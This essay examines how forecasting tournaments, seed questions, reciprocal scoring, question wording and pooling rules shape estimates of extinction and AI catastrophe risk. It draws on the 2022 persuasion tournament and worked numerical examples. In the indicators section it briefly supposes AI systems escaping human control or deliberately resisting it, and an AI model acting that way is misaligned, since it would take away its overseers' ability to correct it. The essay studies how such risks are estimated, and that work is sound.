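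After the tournament, the organisers asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed by 2070. They defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the economy as profoundly. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement was about what such systems would do once they existed. The comparison is rough because the follow-up question did not define extinction.

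The organisers had expected discussion to reduce disagreement between the two groups. But according to Morris, who described the Institute's plans for a second tournament, participants disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views because they faced no risk of embarrassment over a forecast for 2100. In support, they note that those most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones.

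Participants who commented on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave more mundane reasons why people rarely changed their minds. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, often waited more than a week for feedback, and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Another doubted that comment threads were adequate and wanted to set up calls. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But poor conditions for debate can't be the whole explanation, since even the most active participants rarely changed their minds.

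### What the first 38 answers showed

The tournament's shorter-term questions offered another way to choose between the two groups. An evaluator can score all participants on the questions that have resolved, then see what the most accurate ones predicted for 2100. This helps only if the scores reflect lasting skill and that skill carries over to unprecedented events decades away.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 resolved questions out of 172. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. On a bell curve, someone 0.18 standard deviations above the median is ahead of 57% of people. A comparison sample of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

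On these questions, taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups.

Individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecasts may have done slightly better than the no-change formula, but they did not beat the trend formula. The Institute attributes this to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur.

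AI progress was the exception. Both groups underestimated it, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
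| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, the ratio between the probabilities the two groups gave to all four together. But fast progress in AI pushed all four in the same direction. If we treat them as one piece of evidence and use the typical ratio for a single question, the figure is closer to 3 to 1.

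Both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with predictions of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts in both AI and climate expected more technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

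### Why accuracy and risk estimates were unrelated

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The sample could easily have hidden a moderate link between forecasters' accuracy and their views about 2100, though the simplest reading is that accurate and inaccurate forecasters hold the same range of views. With 169 participants, chance alone can move a correlation by about 0.15 in either direction, and the dropouts make that figure larger. Noise in the accuracy scores also weakens any correlation, because it multiplies it by the square root of their reliability. In the hypothetical tournament described earlier, 38 independent questions give a reliability of 0.46, so a true correlation of 0.22 would appear as 0.15.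 If the questions were so closely related that the 38 were equivalent to 15 independent ones, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.15.

The tournament could easily have missed a correlation of −0.3 between accuracy and risk estimates, which would be large enough to matter. If participants' risk estimates typically vary by a factor of ten around their average, someone one standard deviation more accurate than average would give estimates about half the average.

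The organisers may also have asked the wrong questions. Morris writes that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of the short-run questions but disagreed strongly about the risks those questions were supposed to help predict. If both groups give an outcome a 60% chance, whether it happens can't show which group is right about the risks by 2100. Questions about hydrogen prices might still measure general forecasting skill, but they don't test anyone's beliefs about AI.

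It is therefore reasonable to put more weight on the few questions about AI, where the groups did disagree. But those questions were about the speed of progress, which had little effect on the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk. In the follow-up survey, their median rose only to 1% even when they assumed AGI by 2070. Their errors on the benchmarks are a good reason to raise their estimate, perhaps severalfold, but not to replace it with the experts' 3%.

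The lack of correlation is weak evidence against any link, because the small sample and the choice of questions are enough to explain it. A clear correlation would not have been conclusive either, because low forecasts score well in periods with few events, whether or not they estimate the risk correctly.

### Seed questions and Cooke's classical model

An organiser can test a small panel in an afternoon by asking the experts about quantities whose true values the organiser knows but they don't. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out the best-known method of this kind, the classical model, in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and many other hazards.

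The test questions, called seeds, should come from the experts' own field. For AI risk, a seed might be the number of security incidents in an audit that a company has not yet published. For each seed, the expert gives three values, which the true number has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, the ranges should contain about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values across many seeds.

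The *calibration score* measures how far the expert's results depart from those shares. Write N for the number of seeds, p for the expected share in each range and s for the actual share. The analyst calculates

2N × the sum of s ln(s/p) over the four ranges

and looks up how often chance would produce a result at least this large if the expert were perfectly calibrated. The reference is a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score near 0 means that luck is a very unlikely explanation for the errors.

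An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an *information score*, which compares the expert's answer with one that spreads probability evenly over all the values the panel considered plausible. If those values run from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15 for the question, while one who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04.

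An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score multiplied by the information score. Here are three invented experts with ten seeds each:

| | True values in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Expert 2 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 27% |
| Expert 3 | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 3.0 | 0.002% |

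Calibration scores vary much more than information scores, so they largely determine the experts' weights. The pooled forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. The analyst can also exclude experts below a minimum calibration score, choosing the minimum that gives the pooled forecast the best score on the seed questions.

These weights can greatly change a risk estimate. If the three experts gave a catastrophe a 1%, 0.1% and 20% chance, the plain average would be 7%, but the weighted average would be 0.8%. That difference comes entirely from how the experts answered ten questions about ordinary quantities. Luck also affects the weights, since a perfectly calibrated expert would do as badly as Expert 2 about 6% of the time.

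The pooled forecast should be tested on questions the analyst held back, because it will look good on the seed questions that determined its weights. Robert Clemen, in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), left out one seed question at a time from past studies and found that the weighted forecast did not reliably beat one that gave every expert equal weight. Cooke objected that this procedure is biased against his method. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the forecast for that same question.

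In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) held back several seed questions at once. Performance weights did better than equal weights in most of 33 studies. This is respectable evidence that the weights carry over to similar questions, but it is weakened by two limitations. Each test set contained only a few questions, and they judged the results with the same combination of calibration and information that the method rewards.

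The classical model informs a catastrophe estimate only if people who know the limits of their knowledge about ordinary quantities also know them about unprecedented events. The seed questions test probabilities only as extreme as the 5% at either end of an expert's range. An expert who is right about those could still be wrong by a factor of 100 about a 0.1% risk, and ten seed questions would not reveal the error. The method is more convincing for finding experts like the third one, whose 90% ranges miss the true value most of the time, than for choosing between estimates of 0.1% and 1%.

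### How reciprocal scoring works

Reciprocal scoring uses other people's forecasts as the answer key. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed it for questions that nobody can resolve, such as how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. The organiser:

1. recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate;
2. asks each person to predict the median forecast of the other team;
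3. pays each person more the closer they come to that median;
4. uses the teams' medians as the estimate.

Paying forecasters promptly, before the outcome is known, is especially helpful for catastrophes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) explains that someone who can collect a reward only if the disaster doesn't happen does best by giving it a probability of zero.

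The hope is that the easiest way to predict a team of careful forecasters is to work out the right answer, since they will be trying to do the same. But people could coordinate on a lazy answer instead. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In any of these cases, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. However, if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and expect that careful work would lead them to her answer, their best choice is to do it too.

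Forecasters may also expect the other team to be biased and copy the bias, or a friend on the other team may tell them what to say. They may also leave out something that only they know. Karger and colleagues answer that if each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that everyone misses it. But an article found by one person changes the team's median only if the others read it and are persuaded.

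The most serious objection is that the method rewards knowing the consensus. In Lehmann's example, two players in a game earn points for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better by answering "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

A little algebra shows how strong this effect can be. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster cares about being close to the truth, with weight α, and about being close to the other forecasters' average, with weight π. The best forecast is then

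(α × best estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

In their version, each forecaster has only private evidence, which is right on average. A forecaster's best guess about the others is therefore the same as the best guess about the truth, so it pays to be honest. But on AI risk, everyone has seen the same published surveys. Suppose the surveys say 4%, a forecaster's own research points to 10%, and the two deserve equal weight. An honest forecast is 7%. If all the forecasters are in the same position and know it, their best answers are:

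| Importance of matching others, compared with being right | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Equal | 6% |
| Four times as great | 5% |
| Only matching others matters | 4% |

As the reward for matching others grows, people are likely to rely less on their own research and more on what everyone already knows. The 2022 tournament partly avoided this by asking people for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of others' forecasts. But this meant that the reciprocal score did not directly reward accuracy in their own long-run forecasts.

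### Experiments with reciprocal scoring

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online workers to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly divided the workers into three groups. In the first, the five most accurate people would win $100 each. In the second, the $100 prizes would go to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, the organisers would draw the winners at random.

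On a scale where lower is better, the median worker scored −0.53 when paid for accuracy, −0.52 when paid for predicting the superforecasters (reciprocal scoring) and −0.34 with no incentive. The difference between the first two was not significant, but the standard errors imply a margin of roughly 0.14 either way around that difference. Reciprocal scoring could therefore have lost anywhere from none to most of the 0.19 gained by paying for accuracy.

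A second measure used the workers' full ranges as well as their central guesses, and on it the reciprocal group did significantly worse than the group paid for accuracy. But the measure is flawed. It added up the squared distances of all five percentiles from the true value, which rewards people for putting the percentiles close together even when they are very uncertain. Without this flaw, the result would be worrying for rare events, which lie at the ends of such ranges.

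Lehmann points out that this experiment did not test the full method, because the workers predicted superforecasters' answers instead of one another's, and may have assumed that those answers would be close to the truth. The result shows that ordinary people try about as hard to guess a good panel's answer as to guess the outcome, at least for quantities with plenty of data. Lehmann also describes an experiment by Atanasov and colleagues on low-probability events, in which rewarding forecasters with a similar method improved accuracy over no incentive by about as much as rewarding them by Brier score. That is encouraging, but after reviewing more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can verify, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend them yet.

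Karger and colleagues' second study was closer to the full design. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters each estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many fewer would die under each of 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Both thought that combining masks with a stay-at-home order would save the most lives.

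The two teams' forecasts of total deaths were much too low. Their combined median was 280,000 for 2020, when just under 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when nearly 317,000 died in the first nine months. Two independent teams can agree closely on part of a problem while their joint estimate of the total is off by a factor of three. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than what they believed, though the average difference was only about 15%.

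### Who predicted other people best in 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave much lower estimates of risk than those who predicted them worst. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the top and bottom fifths of superforecasters and of experts on the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The top fifth of superforecasters put it at 0.4% and the bottom fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

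The same pattern held for AI. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that group was only five people.

These people may have understood both sides of the argument and found the case for low risk stronger. If so, their estimates deserve more weight, and *The Returns to Science* describes this as plausible. But the same result could appear without any difference in understanding, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose the true median is 1%, and two people each guess halfway, on a ratio scale, between that median and their own belief. Someone who believes 0.5% will guess 0.7%, while someone who believes 20% will guess 4.5%. Both make the same mistake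 to the same degree, but the second guess is much further from the true median.

There is some evidence that this happened. Karger and colleagues (2025) found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. This explanation is incomplete, because the best predictors among superforecasters were well below their group's median rather than close to it. But if the organisers measured errors in percentage points, extremely low beliefs would have added little error. Someone who believed 0.001% would guess 0.03% for a true median of 1%, an error of less than one percentage point.

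Hadshar adds that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups predicted experts' forecasts equally well. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they had an advantage unrelated to judging extinction risk.

An evaluator could separate these explanations by comparing people with the same personal estimate. If those who better predict others' estimates also score better on resolved questions, their skill is more than closeness to the consensus. Hadshar cites evidence of a link between reciprocal scores and short-range accuracy, but there is none yet for forecasts about 2100. Until there is, low estimates from the people who best predict others' estimates are weak evidence that the risk is low.

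### Smaller harms as early indicators

Smaller, earlier events can provide more direct evidence about a catastrophe estimate than any test of the forecasters. For example, if AI systems cause a series of serious accidents before 2030, that might be a reason to raise estimates for 2100. How much to raise them depends on what people who disagree about 2100 expected beforehand.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists, and domain experts gave 9%. A "yes" would therefore favour the experts' outlook by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to 1. Useful indicators are hard to find. In a later project, the institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to search together for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most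 change their minds.

An indicator also has to be relevant to how a catastrophe would happen. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 10% chance that most of humanity then dies. The total is 0.3%. If rapid progress raises the first figure to 60%, the total doubles to 0.6%. Progress alone cannot raise the total above 1%, because it is not evidence about the other two steps. Accidents in which people lost control of a system, or nearly did, would be evidence about the second step.

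*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction and review, recommends naming concrete triggers for reassessment in advance. Its suggested triggers are AI systems independently completing software projects that take several weeks, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Both would be evidence about the first step in the example, so they would be good reasons to revise a timetable but weaker reasons to revise an estimate of how such systems would behave.

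It is tempting to go further and extrapolate from the number of small harms to the number of huge ones. For some hazards, the frequency of events falls by a roughly constant factor each time their size grows tenfold. Suppose AI accidents that kill at least 100 people happened once a year, and accidents became less frequent in proportion to size raised to some power:

| Power | Yearly chance of at least 1 million deaths | Yearly chance of at least 800 million deaths |
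|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 23 billion |

The power has to be estimated from data on past accidents. With 100 accidents and a true power of 1, the usual 95% margin would be about 0.2 either way. When the estimate is extrapolated from 100 deaths to 800 million, that margin makes it uncertain by a factor of 24 in each direction. The extrapolation also assumes that the largest catastrophes have the same causes as the small accidents. Data on deaths from faulty medical advice, however plentiful, could not show how often an AI system might deliberately resist human control.

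Small harms can also change the risk they are used to estimate. A frightening accident might lead governments to impose rules that prevent a larger one, so a catastrophe could become less likely after the accident. Forecasters could therefore reasonably revise their estimates in opposite directions, depending on whether they expect that response.

An organiser should ask panel members in advance how each possible result would change their estimate. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe by 2100 a 1% chance and a serious loss-of-control accident by 2030 a 20% chance, and would raise the first estimate to 3% if the accident happened. Those answers imply an estimate of 0.5% if there is no accident, because 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%. If the person says they would stay at 1% without an accident, their answers contradict each other, and the organiser can point this out at once. If the answers are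 consistent, anyone can check in 2030 whether the person revised their estimate as they said they would.

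## How recruitment, wording and pooling produce a panel's number

A panel's headline figure depends on how the organiser recruited the members, worded the question and combined the answers, whatever tests the members have passed. Any of these choices can change the figure severalfold, even when every member answers honestly.

### Who joins a panel and who leaves

To find experts for its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks, and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided which were experts. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, describes the process in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He calls the group a convenience sample of experts who were willing to spend four months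 forecasting, and he does not claim that they represent experts in general.

People who fear that AI will destroy humanity have more reason to spend four months in a forecasting tournament than people who find the question silly. A reader's comment below *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) quotes the tournament's report as saying that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a charitable movement, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity.

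A rough calculation shows how much this difference could matter. If people in both groups who had attended a meetup gave estimates six times as high as those who hadn't, the experts' extra 33 percentage points of attenders would make their typical estimate 1.8 times as high as the superforecasters' (6 to the power of 0.33). The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was eight times as high (3% against 0.38%). Attenders would have to give estimates about 500 times as high as everyone else's for attendance to explain the whole gap. The 42% covers experts on all subjects, not just AI, and attending a meetup is only one sign of someone's social circle. Still, recruitment from one movement probably explains part of the gap but not most of it.

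Concern about a risk can also affect who accepts an invitation. Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 researchers, of whom 700 put the risk at 1% and 300 put it at 10%. If a tenth of the first group and four-tenths of the second accept, the panel has 70 people at 1% and 120 at 10%. The median estimate is then 10% on the panel, compared with 1% among everyone invited. An organiser can detect this by including one quick question about the risk in the invitation, because some people who decline will still answer it.

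People who think that nobody can put a meaningful probability on AI catastrophe are unlikely to join a panel that asks for one. But an organiser who screened out everyone worried about AI would lose a lot of knowledge, since some people are worried because they have studied the subject. Selection makes a panel's figure hard to generalise, but it doesn't show that the members are wrong.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed a self-selected group, people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 people whose answers from before and after the event could be matched, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 70% afterwards. These people had chosen to attend, had just heard the argument, and were judging what would happen if AI development went ahead unimpeded.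 The 70% is therefore weak evidence of what Harvard students or Americans believe.

Surveys of the wider public give much lower figures, but they also disagree with one another. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that an earlier survey of Americans found a median of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. The public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament found a median of 2%. Williams, who wrote up some of the results, says its respondents were college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States.

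When a panel combines several kinds of people, the mix affects the result. If we treat the two medians for extinction from AI as typical values and take their geometric mean, weighted by group size, a panel with three superforecasters for every AI expert would give 0.64%, while one with three AI experts for every superforecaster would give 1.8%. Organisers should publish each group's figure separately so that readers can see what a different mix would have produced.

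Dropouts can also change a panel's result. Experts left the 2022 tournament far more often than superforecasters did. Karger told 80,000 Hours that this was a big problem for measuring changes of mind, but that it worried him less for the overall figures, because the people who stayed hardly changed their forecasts. That is good reason to think those who left wouldn't have changed theirs much either, but they may have started with different views. An organiser can check this by comparing the two groups' first answers. For a later study of nuclear risk, the Institute surveyed about 100 experts instead of asking them to debate for months.

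### Percentages and "1 in X"

The most striking evidence about wording comes from that public survey of 912 college graduates. The Institute first asked them for percentages. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including these:

- 1 in 2 that a fair coin lands on tails
- 1 in 300,000 that lightning kills a person over a lifetime
- 1 in 10 million that a random newborn becomes president of the United States

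It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians fell enormously:

| Event by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Shown examples and asked for "1 in X" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

Both estimates fell sharply, but their ratio changed little. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. Respondents seem to have had a fairly stable sense of how the two risks compared but very little idea what probability to assign to either.

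*Public opinion about existential risk*, an online survey of 395 Americans, also found a median probability of 5% for human extinction within 100 years. This similarity may not make the percentage answers more trustworthy, because people who treat 5% as a way of saying "unlikely" will give that answer every time someone asks for a percentage. Karger mentions an interview with Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction. When asked whether she meant that there was no chance of it, she said "Not zero" and suggested about 15%.

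The "1 in X" answers are no more reliable. When the Institute repeated the exercise without the lowest examples, several respondents chose the lowest probability still on the list, which suggests that their answers depended on the options offered and weren't estimates of the risk. Karger told 80,000 Hours that these respondents might be badly calibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low.

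The follow-up changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so we can't tell which mattered more. An organiser could separate the two effects by randomly assigning respondents to four groups, which would answer in percentages or as "1 in X", with or without examples. A fifth group could see only examples of common events, such as a die landing on five, to test how much the choice of examples affects the answers.

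At the time of the interview, the Institute had not tried the second wording on superforecasters or experts. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If AI experts were only one-sixth as sensitive to the wording, measured on a ratio scale, their median estimate for extinction from AI would still fall by a factor of nine, from 3% to about 0.33%, slightly below the superforecasters' figure.

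### Testing ways to ask about small probabilities

Researchers can test wordings on rare events with known frequencies, though nobody can check which wording gives the better estimate of extinction. Karger demonstrated this on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking for the chance that a given American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that deadly stings were probably more common and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000.

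The example helped her because she knew something about how stings compare with lightning, but a forecaster has no similar knowledge of how lightning compares with AI. Karger said that a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, was comparing ways of asking about low and middling probabilities. Among the first few hundred people, some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers than others, but he did not yet know whether the result would hold. Karger suggested approaching the harder cases gradually, for example by asking for the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. Past data still help with that question, but technology might change the answer.

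Morris explains that estimates of tiny probabilities are so unstable because people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. The Institute planned to test whether good forecasters contradict themselves about such events, and whether they can estimate the probabilities in simulated worlds where the researchers know the answer. It also planned to replace direct questions with comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning.

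Readers of the post suggested two further methods that take almost no effort. An organiser can ask for the order of magnitude first (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, say) and then ask the person to narrow it down. The organiser can also point out what a pair of answers implies. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median forecasts were 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.38% for extinction from AI by the same date. A person who gave those two answers would be implying that nearly one AI catastrophe in five would end in extinction.

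That implication is worth checking, because the tournament counted any fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction. Another reader pointed out that this means 99.99994% of people dying, and guessed that many forecasters were picturing losses of 99% to 99.99%. Asking forecasters about several sizes of loss in turn would show whether that guess is right.

### What coarse scales throw away

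Some organisations avoid the problem of small numbers by giving forecasters a short list of categories. In 2015 the US National Intelligence Council recommended a seven-point scale running from "remote" to "almost certainly". To see what such scales cost, Mellers and colleagues draw on an analysis of more than 750,000 forecasts by over 1,700 members of the Good Judgment Project. The analysts moved each forecast to the middle of its category and recalculated the Brier scores:

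| Group | Original Brier score | Increase with the official categories | Increase with seven equal categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Trained teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 10.4% |

The best forecasters lost the most, in small part because the same loss is a larger percentage of a smaller score. But with equal categories, the superforecasters also lost about ten times as much as untrained individuals in absolute terms, so their finer distinctions contained real information.

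Jeffrey Friedman, who led the published version of the analysis, says in the Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* that precision helped most with very small probabilities, such as in distinguishing 5% from 2%. This is good evidence against using broad categories for unlikely events, but it doesn't show that anyone can distinguish 0.01% from 0.001%.

Equal-width answer categories are too coarse for estimating the risk of catastrophes. With seven of them, the lowest runs from 0% to 14%. If answers are recorded at the midpoint, 7.1%, a forecaster who believes 0.1% is recorded at 71 times their actual estimate. A slider that moves in whole percentages is better, but someone who believes 0.4% must still choose between 0% and 1%. Organisers should let people type any number, and should ask anyone who enters 0% whether they mean impossible or just very unlikely.

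### Seven answers and three headline figures

The organiser has to combine the panel's answers, which can be very far apart on rare events. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal shows AI experts' answers about extinction in the next few years ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. When the spread is this wide, the panel's number depends heavily on the rule used to pool the answers.

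In an invented example, a panel's seven members put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 30%. There are three common ways to combine their answers. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by seven. The median is the middle answer. To get the geometric mean of odds, the organiser converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the seven odds together, takes the seventh root and converts the result back to a probability.

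| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven members | 6.2% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Without the 30% member | 2.2% | 0.55% | 0.36% |
| Without the 0.01% member | 7.2% | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The headline could truthfully be either "experts see a 6% risk" or "experts see a risk below 1%". The highest estimate accounts for 69% of the mean, so removing that panel member cuts the mean by almost two-thirds. Removing the member with the lowest estimate hardly affects the mean but doubles the geometric mean of odds.

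Using the mean amounts to giving each member a one-in-seven chance of being right. If the organiser believes this, the probability of the catastrophe is 6.2%, because the 30% member might be the one who understands the problem. An organiser who uses the median assumes that the middle member is the best guide and that it doesn't matter how far away the others are. If the highest member said 99% instead of 30%, the median would still be 1%. This limits the effect of mistakes and exaggeration, but it also discards a warning from someone who knows more than the rest.

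The geometric mean of odds suits a panel whose members are all estimating the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, because averaging on a ratio scale then cancels their errors. But it is very sensitive to differences between tiny numbers. If the lowest member said 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the pooled estimate would fall from 0.7% to 0.37%, even though few people could explain why they chose one of those low estimates over the other.

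If anyone answers 0%, the geometric mean of odds is zero, whatever the others say. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament's answers, leaves zeros out when it pools them. This makes the calculation possible but excludes the most sceptical people. If the lowest member of our panel had said 0%, dropping that answer would give 1.4%, while replacing it with 0.0001% would give 0.37%. The treatment of one zero can therefore matter as much as the choice of pooling rule. An organiser who drops or replaces zeros should show both results.

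Rounding has similar effects. If the form had not accepted estimates below 1%, the three members with the lowest estimates would have had to enter 1%. The median would be the same and the mean would rise only to 6.6%, but the geometric mean of odds would rise from 0.7% to 2.6%.

### When the mean is the right number for a decision

The mean's sensitivity to high answers is sometimes what a decision requires. Suppose a government can spend $3 billion to remove the risk of a $100 billion loss. The precaution is worth buying at the mean probability of 6.2%, which gives an expected loss of $6.2 billion, but not at the median of 1%, which gives an expected loss of $1 billion.

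Expected loss is the probability of the event multiplied by the size of the loss. A government that doesn't know which member is right can average the expected losses under each member's estimate, weighting each by how likely that member is to be right. With equal weights, this gives the same answer as using the mean probability. Using the median would leave out the possibility that the member who estimated 10% or the one who estimated 30% is right, and most of the expected loss comes from that possibility.

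The government doesn't have to believe that the highest member deserves a full one-seventh of the weight. The other six average 2.2%, so giving the highest member a weight of w makes the pooled estimate

w × 30% + (1 − w) × 2.2%

This reaches 3%, the point at which the precaution pays for itself, when w is about 3%. The government then has to judge whether the member with the highest estimate has at least a 3% chance of being right, which is easier to argue about than the merits of means and medians. If the 30% turns out to be a typing error or an answer to a different question, the weight should be zero. A government that cares about more than the average loss, or that can gather more evidence before spending, will need more than this number.

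### Pushing a pooled forecast away from 50%

In the Good Judgment Project, the most successful pooling rule started from average log odds. The project then applied an exponent, estimated from past results, to move the pooled forecast towards 0% or 100%. Forecasters call this *extremising*. Writing a for the exponent, the rule is

adjusted odds = (pooled odds)ᵃ

Extremizing, which moves a pooled forecast further from 50%, works when panel members have different evidence. If several people each have one good reason to expect an election win, and each cautiously says 70%, someone who knew all their reasons would be more confident than any of them. Raising the pooled odds to the power of 1.5 changes the forecast from 70% to 78%. If they all have the same reason, the forecast should stay at 70%.

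The same exponent drastically lowers small probabilities. It would turn our panel's 0.7% into 0.06%, twelve times lower, and an exponent of 2 would turn the 0.7% into 0.005%. Estimating the exponent from ordinary political questions provides no evidence that the same correction suits forecasts of catastrophes.

Extremising, which pushes a pooled estimate away from 50%, can move a rare-event estimate in the wrong direction. Neyman gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times more likely to be positive for those who have it. After one positive result, the patient's chance of having the disease is about 1%. If two doctors have each seen a positive result from a different, independent test, both say 1%, and so does every pooling rule in the table above. Anyone who knew both results would say 9%, so the pooled estimate should rise, but extremising would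 lower it.

The two doctors' evidence moves them away from the base rate of 0.1%, so a correction should push the pooled forecast further from the base rate, not from 50%:

adjusted odds = base-rate odds × (pooled odds / base-rate odds)ᵃ

With two independent tests and an exponent of 2, this gives the right answer of 9%. On many political questions the starting point is near 50%, so the two corrections give similar results. There is no agreed base rate for an AI catastrophe, and panel members have mostly read the same arguments, so the safest choice is not to extremise their forecasts at all.

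### The uncertainty of a small panel's figure

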